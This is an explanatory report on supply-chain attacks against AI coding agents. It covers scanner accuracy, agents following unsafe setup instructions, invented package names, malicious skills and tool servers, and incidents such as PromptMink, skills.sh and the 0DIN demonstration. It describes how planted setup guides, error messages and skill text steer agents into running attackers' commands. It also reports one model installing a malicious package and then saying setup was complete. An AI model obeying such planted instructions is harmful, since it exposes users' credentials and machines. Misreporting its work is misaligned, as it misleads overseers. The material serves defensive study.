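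The account opened 16 pull requests across nine repositories. Hamsen and colleagues date its activity from 27 February to 2 March, while BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* says the campaign ended on 28 February. Some targets suffered much more than Datadog. The security company StepSecurity reports that the attacker stole an access token from awesome-go, a popular list of software. Robert writes that the attacker took over the repository of the security scanner Trivy, deleted all its releases and published a malicious editor extension.

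A detector that reads pull requests needs to finish before any workflow runs code from them. Otherwise it can only report an attack in progress, as happened at Datadog. The tj-actions and Nx attacks of 2025, which Datadog uses to test BewAIre, also targeted secrets in automated workflows.

### Package scanners outside the laboratory

No outsider seems to have published a test of BewAIre. The closest comparisons are tests of other detectors on many real packages, though some of the researchers built the detectors they tested.

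Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, ran their own trained classifier on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in 2025. They identified 216 as malicious, or about one in 426. The table shows the results at different alarm thresholds.

| False positive rate | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 (90.7%) | 9,152 | 2.1% |
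| 1% | 180 (83.3%) | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 (42.6%) | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 (35.6%) | 35 | 68.8% |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work, so only the last two settings would suit them. PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false positives. The detection rates in the table may be too high. The researchers took the malicious releases from public databases and from alarms they checked by hand, so a malicious release nobody had noticed would have counted as benign.

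At a false positive rate of 0.05%, this classifier caught about a third of the malicious releases, while Datadog's figures imply that BewAIre catches 87% of malicious pull requests at 0.03%. A language model that reads the code may be better than a classifier that counts features. But BewAIre could also do worse outside Datadog's curated data, as an earlier version of the classifier did outside a standard collection of packages. At a false positive rate of 1%, that version caught 95% of the malicious packages in the collection and only about 69% of those in a live feed from PyPI.

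GuardDog's results also vary greatly between tests. Montaruli and colleagues found that it detected only 6.6% of malicious Python packages when they held it to a false positive rate of 1%. In the npm study, it detected 90% of malicious packages with a false positive rate of 2.5%. The ecosystems, samples and settings all differed, so a scanner's score for one registry may not apply to another.

A detector's precision on a live registry can be much better than PyPI's experience suggests. *MalGuard* (2025) checked 64,348 new PyPI packages from late 2024 and early 2025 and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious, a precision of 78%. Most of the 31 false alarms were harmless demonstration packages that called functions attackers also use. Nobody searched the unflagged packages for missed attacks, so the detection rate is unknown.

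Detectors can also compare a new version of a package with the previous one. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues kept only the new code, which shrank the input by 95% on average. Their best model then flagged all 209 malicious samples and only 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates.

These numbers look better than BewAIre's, but 163 of the 209 samples were copies of well-known packages with the same general kind of attack added. Mild disguises designed to confuse language models still got malicious code past them. The 0.4% false positive rate would also burden a registry. npm receives about 15 updates a minute, or 21,600 a day, which would produce roughly 86 false alarms.

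Language models may also have seen famous attacks during training. *MalTotal* (2026) reports that its detector still performed well on 260 malicious packages published after the release of the two models it examined, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for that detector's good scores.

A company has fewer packages to scan than a registry because it needs to check only the ones it uses. Montaruli and colleagues followed 584 Python dependencies at a large software company for 37 days, with their classifier at its 10% setting. It raised 46 false alarms across 1,596 releases, or 1.24 a day. At that rate, the 80 or so packages behind an average npm installation would produce about five false alarms a month, few enough for the company to check by hand. No attack hit the company's dependencies during the trial, so it measured only false alarms.

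## Packages that agents choose and install

A company can scan the packages it already uses, but a coding agent can add a new one during a task and run it before anyone looks at it. Suppose someone at the booking company asks the agent to make the service text patients the day before an appointment. The service has no code for sending texts, so the agent looks for a package that can send them.

### From a task to a running package

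To install a package, an agent needs its name, which it may find in the project's documentation, in a skill or on the web, or recall from training. A tool could check the name against a list of approved packages or warn that it closely resembles a popular package's name, but usually none does.

The package manager then picks a version and a source. Some projects list a second source beside the public registry, often for private packages. Pip, Python's standard installer, checks both and installs the higher version, so whoever runs the second source can override a public package. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The project's lockfile doesn't prevent it, because it has no entry yet for a package the agent has just chosen.

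Pip can still run a package's setup code during installation, while npm now ignores most install scripts. The agent then usually imports the package to see whether it works, which runs the package's main code even if the installer blocked the scripts.

If the harness requires approval for the install command, a person could stop the agent at that point. Otherwise, a colleague may not see the new dependency until the pull request. Rejecting it there protects the booking service, but the package's code has already run on the agent's machine.

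### Unsafe setup instructions

In July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf published a study of what agents do when a project's own setup instructions are unsafe. The attacker in their tests edits only documentation and setup files, and the agent does the rest. They tested nine combinations of harness and model:

- Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5
- GitHub's Copilot CLI with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6
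- OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini
- Cursor, which chose the model itself

Each agent had to install a small Python project's dependencies and check that its main module could be imported. The table gives totals for all nine combinations. An agent "caught" a problem if it avoided or reported it before installing anything unsafe.

| Problem in the setup instructions | Runs caught | Combinations that caught it every time |
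|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 (99%) | 7 |
| Misspelling in the project's main settings file | 270 of 270 (100%) | 9 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 6 |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) | 3 |
| Two files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 (100%) | 9 |
| 377 misspellings in one list | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3 |
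| Second source that overrides a public package | 55 of 90 (61%) | 5 |
| Untrusted source on the same machine | 17 of 90 (19%) | 1 |
| Untrusted source on the internet | 30 of 90 (33%) | 3 |
| Untrusted source hidden in a dependency list | 25 of 90 (28%) | 1 |
| Build file that redirects the installer | 30 of 90 (33%) | 2 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 (0%) | 0 |
| Error message that suggests a package | 90 of 90 (100%) | 9 |

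Agents were much better at noticing a wrong package name than a wrong package source. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models have read many security warnings about misspelled packages, whereas adding an extra source is routine and seldom malicious. By their rough count, over 5,500 README files on GitHub include one.

The source results need careful interpretation. Agents sometimes avoided an overridden package because they had split the installation into separate commands to prevent version conflicts, without showing any suspicion. Trusting a source on the same machine can also be reasonable, since developers run package servers locally for testing.

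Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every source problem in every run. Before refusing the source on the same machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that looked for passwords and keys. Sonnet 4.6 installed the same package in most of its runs, and in one it reported that setup was complete.

Results depended on the harness as well as the model. With Opus 4.8 and a source on the same machine, Claude Code did better than Copilot CLI, but with Sonnet 4.6 and a source on the internet, Copilot CLI did better. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause before each command for the first result and Copilot's security instructions for the second. But the harnesses differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which feature is responsible. The runs were also automated, so nobody read the commands during the pause.

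### Warnings that came too late

The agent tried to install the wrong package in 91 of the runs with a single misspelled or altered name, and it flagged the problem afterwards in 68 of those 91. The names were unregistered, so nothing harmful ran, but an attacker who had registered one could have run code before the warning.

A warning after installation is more useful for vulnerable versions, because the flaw does nothing until someone exploits it. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing the package in 43 of 60 runs. The other seven combinations produced no such warning in 210 runs. In a separate test, npm printed a warning after installing each of 20 vulnerable packages. Opus relayed all 20 warnings, and GPT-5.5 relayed one.

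The models often missed problems that they could identify when prompted. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in 10 out of 10 runs, then identified it every time the user asked for a quick security review. An instruction to check sources raised the three Codex models' detection of the hidden source from 0 of 15 runs to 14 of 15. The same models had caught 9 of 30 in the main test without any instruction, so the real gain is probably smaller. The instruction to check sources didn't help with vulnerable versions, but when Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, its score on one vulnerable package rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

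In real projects, agents seem to choose vulnerable package versions slightly more often than people do. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of 117,062 dependency changes by Singla and colleagues, in which agents selected a known-vulnerable version 2.46% of the time and people did so 1.64% of the time.

### A check before the command runs

Bagmar and Saraf also built a program of about 400 lines that examines each pip install command before Claude Code runs it. The program checks whether:

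- the name is very close to that of a popular package
- the package exists
- its first release is less than 30 days old
- its source is on a trusted list
- a dependency list contains a hidden source
- the command changes the installer's settings
- a public database lists a vulnerability in that version

If any check fails, the program blocks the command and gives the agent the reason. It caught 10 of the 11 kinds of problem tested. It missed the package suggested by an error message, because that package was real and nothing about it looked wrong. All the models caught this one by checking where the suggestion came from.

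The test is a weak guide to how the program would do against new attacks, because Bagmar and Saraf wrote the program with these problems in mind. The program also reads only pip install commands, so it doesn't cover installers that take package names from a project file. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. A company that uses obscure or very new packages would probably get more false alarms, particularly from the age check.

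### A repository with nothing malicious in it

Checking names and sources can't help if the harmful command arrives only after installation. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrated this in June 2026. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes an ordinary-looking project whose setup guide tells users to install the dependencies and then run an initialisation command. Until someone runs that command, the program stops with an error message that repeats the instruction.

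Claude Code hit the error and ran the command. This started a script that read a setting from an internet record the attacker controlled and ran the result as a command. The attacker then had remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions, while the terminal showed only that the environment was ready.

Nobody could tell from the repository what the fetched command would do, and the attacker could change the command after a review without editing any files. But the script visibly ran whatever text came back, and a careful reviewer could reject it for that, so Hall and Engelbrecht overstate the case when they write that no scanner would ever catch the attack. They don't give a success rate, so it's unclear how often an agent would fall for the attack.

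Claude Code obeyed the error message in the 0DIN project, although every agent in the setup study rejected one. In the setup study, the suggested package appeared nowhere in the project's instructions, and agents cited this as a reason for suspicion. In the 0DIN project, the error message matched the setup guide, but the attacker wrote both, so the match did not show that the message was trustworthy.

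Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including scripts and any text those scripts fetch. The agent would then have to run the exact text it showed, because a second lookup could return something different. A rule that blocks connections to unknown addresses could also have stopped the attacker from taking control.

### Package names that models invent

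Language models occasionally recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models' output includes packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024, then checked the packages against lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages in commercial models' output didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. They found 205,474 different made-up names.

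*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with the same questions and five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named didn't exist. DeepSeek, the open model, was no worse than the rest. These figures, from November 2026, replace an earlier range of 4.6–6.1%, for which Churilov had counted some correct code as mistakes.

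All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Not all 104 are available, because the registries block some names. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

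Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, and people registered names on it no more often than other names. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

These percentages describe models answering from memory. An agent that tries to install a missing package usually gets an error and can look for the right name, so the main danger is invented names that someone has already registered. Bagmar and Saraf also gave seven models a project that used the package Celery without naming it in the documentation. All seven chose the correct name in every run, but a single well-known package is an easy test. An attacker may also be able to make agents invent more names by writing a harmless-looking skill, an attack that *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) considers.

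Checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of their package recommendations as invented, but about half of those names were already on PyPI. The paper describes these as squatted names or poor-quality lookalikes. They aren't necessarily malicious, and at least one, taskgraph, belongs to a real Mozilla project.

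### The spread of react-codeshift

On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift, an npm package name that already appeared in 237 GitHub repositories although nobody had published the package. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository. A model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People then copied the skills, mostly along with the whole repository, and one person translated them into Japanese.

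Eriksen published a harmless placeholder package. It was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which he attributes to automated copying and scanning, and then one to four times a day. He believes the later downloads came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero. But his chart covers only five days after the first, and download counts don't show who or what made the request. No major project had copied the skills, so an attacker might have reached few machines.

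People also make this mistake without AI. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, to a package that didn't exist.

### PromptMink

In the PromptMink campaign, the package that the project listed looked fine, but the harmful code was in that package's dependencies. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report by the security company ReversingLabs, describes how the attackers published packages with working cryptocurrency features and detailed documentation. Each listed many well-known dependencies along with one or two that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed a harmful dependency, the attackers replaced it and kept the package that listed it, along with any reputation that package had built up.

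Press accounts give different dates because they describe different events. The Hacker News (2026) dates the harmful package's first upload to October 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* says that it was added to a trading project in February 2026. Pezo gives the full sequence:

- **September 2025:** the attackers published the first harmful package that ReversingLabs found in the campaign, @hash-validator/v2, and soon afterwards the presentable @solana-launchpad/sdk.
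- **7 October 2025:** npm replaced the harmful package with a placeholder. The attackers released the same code that day as @validate-sdk/v2, the package in the press accounts.
- **28 February 2026:** a commit with Claude Opus as co-author added @solana-launchpad/sdk to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency by itself. This brought in @validate-sdk/v2.

The co-author credit shows that Claude helped with the commit, but not whether Claude or the person using it chose the package. Pezo argues that the attackers wrote their documentation to attract coding agents and fooled agents more often than people. His evidence is this commit and a January post by an AI agent that had used the same package. Two cases are too few to show that agents were fooled more often, especially since agents are more likely than people to leave a public record of what they installed.

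The campaign included more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. To find the theft, a reviewer would have had to examine the dependencies of the package that the agent chose, not just the package itself. In later versions, the attackers hid the harmful code in compiled programs, which are harder for people and language models to read.

### Controls at installation

An allow-list, or list of trusted sources, stops the attacks that agents missed most often in the setup study, if the check also applies to sources hidden in files and settings. The list is easy to maintain for a company that uses only the public registry. Other companies must add exceptions, which are common. For example, over 10,000 Python dependency lists on GitHub point to a separate source run by the project behind PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

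Some agents can also restrict which addresses they contact. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* explains that in 2025 OpenAI let users of its cloud-based Codex agent choose between no internet access, full access, a list of approved domains and a setting for common dependencies. Internet access was off by default. But an agent whose list includes npm can download any malicious package hosted there, including PromptMink's.

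A list of approved packages is stricter. It blocks misspelled and invented package names, and it would have stopped PromptMink unless someone had approved the harmful dependency. But someone has to assess every new package and all its transitive dependencies. The booking company adds few packages and could probably manage this, while a team that tries new libraries every day would find it slow. The list doesn't help when an attacker takes over a package already on it.

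**Waiting periods.** Refusing packages published in the last few days gives researchers and scanners time to find a malicious release. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in which people downloaded malicious versions over 119,000 times in under three hours. The registry took about three hours to remove the altered versions of axios. A one-day wait would have protected a company from the axios attack and probably from the LiteLLM one.

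The wait has to apply to each release, because the 30-day check in Bagmar and Saraf's program tests only when a package first appeared, and both of these packages were old. Waiting wouldn't have stopped PromptMink, whose harmful package had been on npm for nearly five months when the commit added it. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through.

**Disabling install scripts** stops theft during installation, but someone has to approve exceptions for packages that need their scripts. It wouldn't have stopped the test package in the setup study, which acted when a program loaded it, or PromptMink, which stole secrets through functions that pretended to check data. It also has no effect on a command that the agent runs later, as in the 0DIN demonstration. The main benefit is a short delay between downloading a package and running it, which is useful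 only if someone or something examines the package then.

**Human approval.** An approval step gives a person back the chance to notice a wrong name or address. When npx, npm's tool for running packages, needs to download one, it shows the name and asks whether to proceed. Eriksen points out that the prompt doesn't show whether the package is safe, and says that everyone agrees to proceed. He hasn't measured this, but it seems plausible for people who see the same question many times a day.

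Approval would probably work better if the harness requested it only for packages new to the project, and showed each package's source, release date, full list of dependencies, and any popular package with a similar name. Reviewers would be interrupted less often and have a better chance of spotting a problem, but the agent would have to wait for an answer. If the booking company can't spare someone to answer, it can let the agent install packages in a sandbox that holds no real keys or patient data, and have a person approve each new dependency before it goes into the service.

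## Skills, plugins, tool servers and agent configuration files

A skill can affect an agent as soon as the agent reads it, whereas a package does nothing until a program runs its code. Tool servers and configuration files can affect an agent in the same way as skills, and some of them start programs before the user has typed a request.

Suppose the booking company gives its agent a tool server for querying the appointment database, as well as the deployment skill. The repository also has a file explaining how the team writes tests, and a settings file listing commands the agent may run without asking. Each of these can change what the agent does on the company's machines, even though none is part of the booking program.

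### What each item contains and when it loads

| Item | Contents | When it loads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, often with scripts and further documents | Header at the start of a session, the rest when a request matches | Steer the agent; its scripts run with the agent's permissions |
| Plugin | A bundle that may include skills, hooks and tool servers | Each part at its usual time | Anything its parts can do |
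| Local tool server | A program and descriptions of its tools | Usually when the agent starts | Run with the user's permissions |
| Remote tool server | The same, on someone else's machine | When the agent connects | See what the agent sends and reply with text |
| Instruction file | Standing advice, such as AGENTS.md | Start of a session | Steer the agent |
| Hook | A command tied to an event, such as the start of a session | When the event happens | Run with the user's permissions |
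| Settings file | Permissions and other options | Start of a session | Let commands run, or tool servers start, without a further question |

The details vary between agents. According to *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a skill's header in Claude Code can list tools that the agent may use without asking. This permission lasts until the user's next message. It adds to the agent's existing permissions but does not override rules that forbid a command.

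A local tool server is an ordinary program, so it can read any file the user can, including other projects and stored keys. The agent may ask the user for permission before it uses one of the server's tools, but by then the server is already running. A remote server can't read the company's disk directly and receives only what the agent sends, which for a database tool could include patient names.

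Skills usually run with the agent's permissions rather than their own. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, warns that a malicious skill can therefore act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. At the booking company, a malicious deployment skill would have access to the deployment key.

One item can also install another. Guo and colleagues found that a malicious skill on the ClawHub marketplace wrote a hook into Claude Code's settings. Every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder wouldn't have removed the hook.

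### Harmful instructions in ordinary sentences

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes skills as a new kind of dependency, in which an attacker can put the harmful part in ordinary sentences as well as in code. A scanner that reads only the scripts misses anything harmful in the text. According to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, traditional code and malware scanners often can't detect attacks of this kind.

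Reading a skill's instructions isn't enough to tell whether they are malicious. A company's deployment skill might include an instruction to upload the server logs to a certain address before each release. The same wording could describe routine logging or theft, depending on whether the address belongs to the company's logging service or to a stranger. Legitimate skills also include instructions to install helpers, use passwords and follow strict rules about how to respond. A reviewer has to check whether each instruction makes sense for the task the skill advertises.

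Some attacks combine text instructions with a script. The agent follows the instructions and prepares a file, which the script then uses to do the damage, so neither part looks clearly malicious alone.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, carried malicious payloads in the platform's first weeks. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk's count of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or about 2%. Much of the difference is probably due to different standards of proof and different dates. Dates matter because one campaign can upload hundreds of skills and a marketplace can remove them all in a day.

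### MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues published the MalSkillBench benchmark in June 2026 to test detectors on both parts of a skill. Its 3,944 malicious skills consist of 703 real ones, 3,214 written by a model and 27 from the test suites of existing detectors.

To find the real malicious skills, the researchers gathered names and accounts from security reports, then searched marketplaces for those skills and others by the same authors. When a marketplace had already removed a skill, they recovered it from the repository's history. Two researchers read each skill and confirmed it was malicious. In 607 of the 703, the attack was a fake prerequisite, a program the user or agent supposedly had to install first. Only 12 were meant to change the agent's goals, identity or rules.

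The generated skills came from a version of the Qwen3.5 model with its tendency to refuse removed. The model was given examples from real malicious packages and collections of manipulative prompts, and it hid similar attacks inside copies of popular benign skills.

When a coding agent ran the candidate skills, the recorded files, commands and network connections usually confirmed harmful code. Harmful instructions often left no trace in these records, so a second model judged the agent's response. Code attacks passed this confirmation step 94.5% of the time, and instruction attacks passed 75.8% of the time. Two researchers checked 300 of the accepted skills by hand and agreed with every label.

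Guo and colleagues tested 12 configurations of detectors that can scan skills, and they break down the results by attack type for four of them. The false positive rates below are calculated from the number of alarms on the 4,000 benign skills.

| Detector | Harmful code caught | Harmful instructions caught | Split attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules and model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
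| AI-Infra-Guard, model | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules and model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

There is no separate false positive rate for code and for instructions, because the detectors judged each benign skill as a whole.

The paper's detailed results don't match the claim in its abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on instruction attacks. Sentry's scanner caught nearly all of these attacks, and the large drops in detection were in the other tools. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-based mode did worst on skills that told the agent to slip biased or false content into its answers, catching only 36% and 32% of them.

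Even the good scores for instructions may be too high, because the benchmark includes attacks that the test agent recognised and refused, and these are probably easier for a model-based detector to spot.

Sentry's false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one skill in 50 were malicious, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct, given its false positive rate and its overall detection rate of 98.4%. VirusTotal flagged just four benign skills but missed 78% of the malicious ones.

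Package scanners didn't work well on skills. GuardDog, which caught about 90% of malicious npm packages in an earlier test, caught 15% of the malicious skills. Pairing a package scanner with a filter for manipulative prompts didn't solve the problem. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most benign ones. When both tools had to flag a skill, most pairs missed most attacks or still flagged too many benign skills. The scanner examined the code and the filter examined the instructions, but neither checked whether the code and instructions together fitted the advertised task.

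### SkillGate

In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to make this kind of check efficient enough to run before every installation. SkillGate sits between the agent and the source of the skill. It first searches the skill's text for 530 suspicious patterns and accepts a file with no matches. If there are matches, it sends only the passages around them to a language model, which labels them safe, suspicious or malicious. Depending on the label and the model's confidence, SkillGate then allows the skill, warns the user, sets the file aside for a person to read, or blocks it.

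The test, published in July 2026, used 1,500 real benign skills and 150 malicious ones that researchers wrote by hand. The figures for the two tools that called a model are averages of three runs.

| Tool | Detection rate | False positive rate | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% | 540 |
| ClawVet, rules only | 89.3% | 50.4% | 0 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 47.3% | 17.4% | 0 |
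| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 18.0% | 0.7% | 1,650 |

SkillGate sent the model about 77% less text than reading every file in full would have. It took an average of 0.8 seconds per file, compared with 6.3 seconds for Cisco's scanner with a model. Reading every file in full raised the detection rate slightly, to 80.4%, and the false positive rate to 1.8%.

SkillGate's pattern search matched 135 of the 150 malicious files, so the other 15 never reached the model. A better model could raise the detection rate to 90% at most unless the patterns also improved.

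Using the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, Cisco's scanner caught 92.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 18.0% in the SkillGate test. The samples differed, but the severity threshold probably matters a lot too. In the SkillGate test, Yang and colleagues counted only findings that the scanner rated critical, because this threshold gave it the best combined score on their data. It also cut the false positive rate to 0.7%, compared with 36.6% in MalSkillBench. Companies comparing scanners should therefore ask vendors which threshold they used to measure each rate.

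At SkillGate's rates, about 58% of alarms would be correct if one skill in 50 were malicious, compared with 8% for Sentry's scanner. However, the benign skills in MalSkillBench were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub and may have been harder to judge.

Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker unaware of SkillGate, and hand-written samples may not resemble real campaigns. The installation check reads only a skill's text files, so the booking company would still need another way to examine the scripts.

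### Risky settings in public repositories

Scanners for malicious skills don't tell a company whether its own settings leave it exposed. Kapner and colleagues looked for risky settings in 3,171 public GitHub repositories, of which 2,660 were assembled agent set-ups and 511 were collections of skills. In September 2026 they reported that 409 of the set-ups, or 15.4%, had at least one of three security problems:

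- 260 named a tool server's package without fixing its version
- 101 had a skill that gave itself broad permission to use tools without asking
- 67 let the agent run a broad class of commands without asking

Of the 1,063 set-ups that used tool servers, 24.5% left a version unpinned. Starting the agent in these set-ups can download a newer release that nobody at the company has seen, although a cached copy sometimes delays this.

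These findings had only limited human confirmation. A second program repeated the checks and agreed with the first on nearly every finding, but the same team wrote both, and both wrongly treated permission to use the file-search command `find` as permission to run any other command through it. Claude Code's documentation rules this out, so the researchers removed 62 findings.

One author also reviewed the results by hand and agreed with the study's labels in 93.3% of 743 judgements on an earlier, wider set of rules. For the 157 harder cases that a model had decided, agreement fell to 70.7%, with a kappa score of 0.23 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). No outside reviewer took part, and nobody checked a sample of unflagged repositories, so the number of missed problems is unknown.

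That matters less for the headline figure, because most of the disputed cases concerned other rules and it is easy to check whether a line of configuration names a version. The share of set-ups with any reported problem, including formatting errors, would stay between 17.8% and 18.3% whether every disputed case were rejected or accepted.

A risky setting isn't evidence of an attack, and some of these teams may run their agents in a sandbox. The study's sample also over-represents repositories whose owners advertise their agent tools. The figures show how often teams publish such settings, but not how often the settings lead to harm.

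### The skills.sh campaign

An open version is dangerous because whoever controls the source can change it later. In July 2026, an attacker did this on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign.

On 2 July the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a very similar name. By 5 July unchanged copies of the real skills had appeared on skills.sh and begun to collect installs. The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July, but the skills stayed clean until 11 July. That day the attacker added a set-up guide in seven places in the repository, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program that searched for passwords and keys in more than 100 locations. The leading skill was eighth on the registry's trending list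 the same day.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. An agent opened the set-up guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and several skills pointed to other skills that led to the guide. Anyone who read only the first page of a skill would have missed the command. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported version and steered agents away from the genuine package.

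Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a test environment for a conference talk. The test agents followed the guide, and the researchers saw the program collecting credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

The malicious skills had been available for about three weeks. The same attacker had published two malicious packages on PyPI that month, and other researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This evidence comes from only one attacker, but it suggests that far fewer people were watching the skill registry than PyPI.

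By the end, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills, but nobody knows how many machines ran the malicious program. Vercel counts each install, so one person or automated system can appear many times, and the total adds up several skills from the same repository. Individual skills showed counts close to 300,000, as one might expect if many users installed the whole family together. Some of the installs also came before 11 July, while the skills were still clean.

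Removing a skill from the registry doesn't remove installed copies, which users still have to delete by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. If the malicious program may have run, Zenity Labs advises replacing every password and key it could have reached.

### What approval at installation covers

A careful reviewer who read the Paperclip skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong with them. By 11 July their contents had changed under the same names, so an approval from 5 July would no longer have shown that the skills were safe.

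Tool servers have the same weakness. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported malicious code in postmark-mcp, an npm package that provides a tool server for sending email. The package imitated one from the email company Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked normally, but the next added a single line that secretly copied every email to an outside address. Koi's automated scanner caught it by flagging a change in behaviour between versions. A user who had tested an earlier version and then let the package update itself would have had no warning.

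Pinning a version means recording the exact release or commit the company approved and refusing any other. A copy of the skills pinned on 5 July would have stayed clean, but one pinned on 12 July would have kept the malicious guide, so someone still has to read the version before pinning it.

A pin also covers only the files it names. A pinned skill may contain an instruction to download a program from an address whose owner can change the program at any time, as the Paperclip guide did. A reviewer who finds such an instruction should reject the skill or store an approved copy of the program. The operator of a remote tool server can change everything on it, and the company using it has no file to pin.

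Reviewing each update makes up for some of this. The reviewer reads only what changed since the approved version, then moves the pin. On 11 July the reviewer would have seen a new document with instructions for the agent to fetch a program from an unfamiliar address and run it. That is much easier to notice than a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code. The booking company has one skill and one tool server, so it could review every update this way, as long as it read all the linked documents and scripts.

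Pinning a tool server delays security fixes until someone approves them. Waiting a few days before accepting an update would have protected companies from the altered versions of axios, but it wouldn't have been enough on skills.sh, where the attack went unnoticed for three weeks.

### Projects that start programs when opened

A repository can contain its own agent configuration, so a developer may load a stranger's tool server without choosing to install anything. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, shows how this works in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

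When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, each of these agents shows a prompt asking whether to trust the folder, with "yes" as the default answer. A malicious project can define a tool server in one file and approve it in another. Once the developer presses Enter, the agent starts the server as an ordinary program with the developer's permissions. The server starts before the model has read a request or called a tool, so the model has no opportunity to refuse the attack.

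The four prompts differed in how much they disclosed. Gemini CLI listed the project's tool servers by name. Cursor CLI warned about tool servers in general, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only whether the user trusted the folder. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt had warned that the project could run code through tool servers and offered to open the project with those servers switched off.

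Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who trusts the folder consents to the project's whole configuration, so a server that starts afterwards is working as designed. Adversa AI accepts that this is Anthropic's decision to make, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. Anthropic didn't answer a request for comment, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. Adversa AI tested the other three agents only after Anthropic replied, and concluded that they all followed the same convention, which it couldn't sensibly report to one vendor at a time.

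Anthropic has a point, because running a stranger's project has always been risky and many projects execute code as soon as a developer builds them. But the prompt in the tested version referred to Claude working with files "here", and a tool server can reach files anywhere on the machine. Claude Code was stricter about a setting that lets Claude use its own tools without asking. If a project tried to turn this setting on, the developer saw a separate red warning with "no" as the default. Kapner and colleagues note that since version 2.1.257 a project can't turn the setting on.

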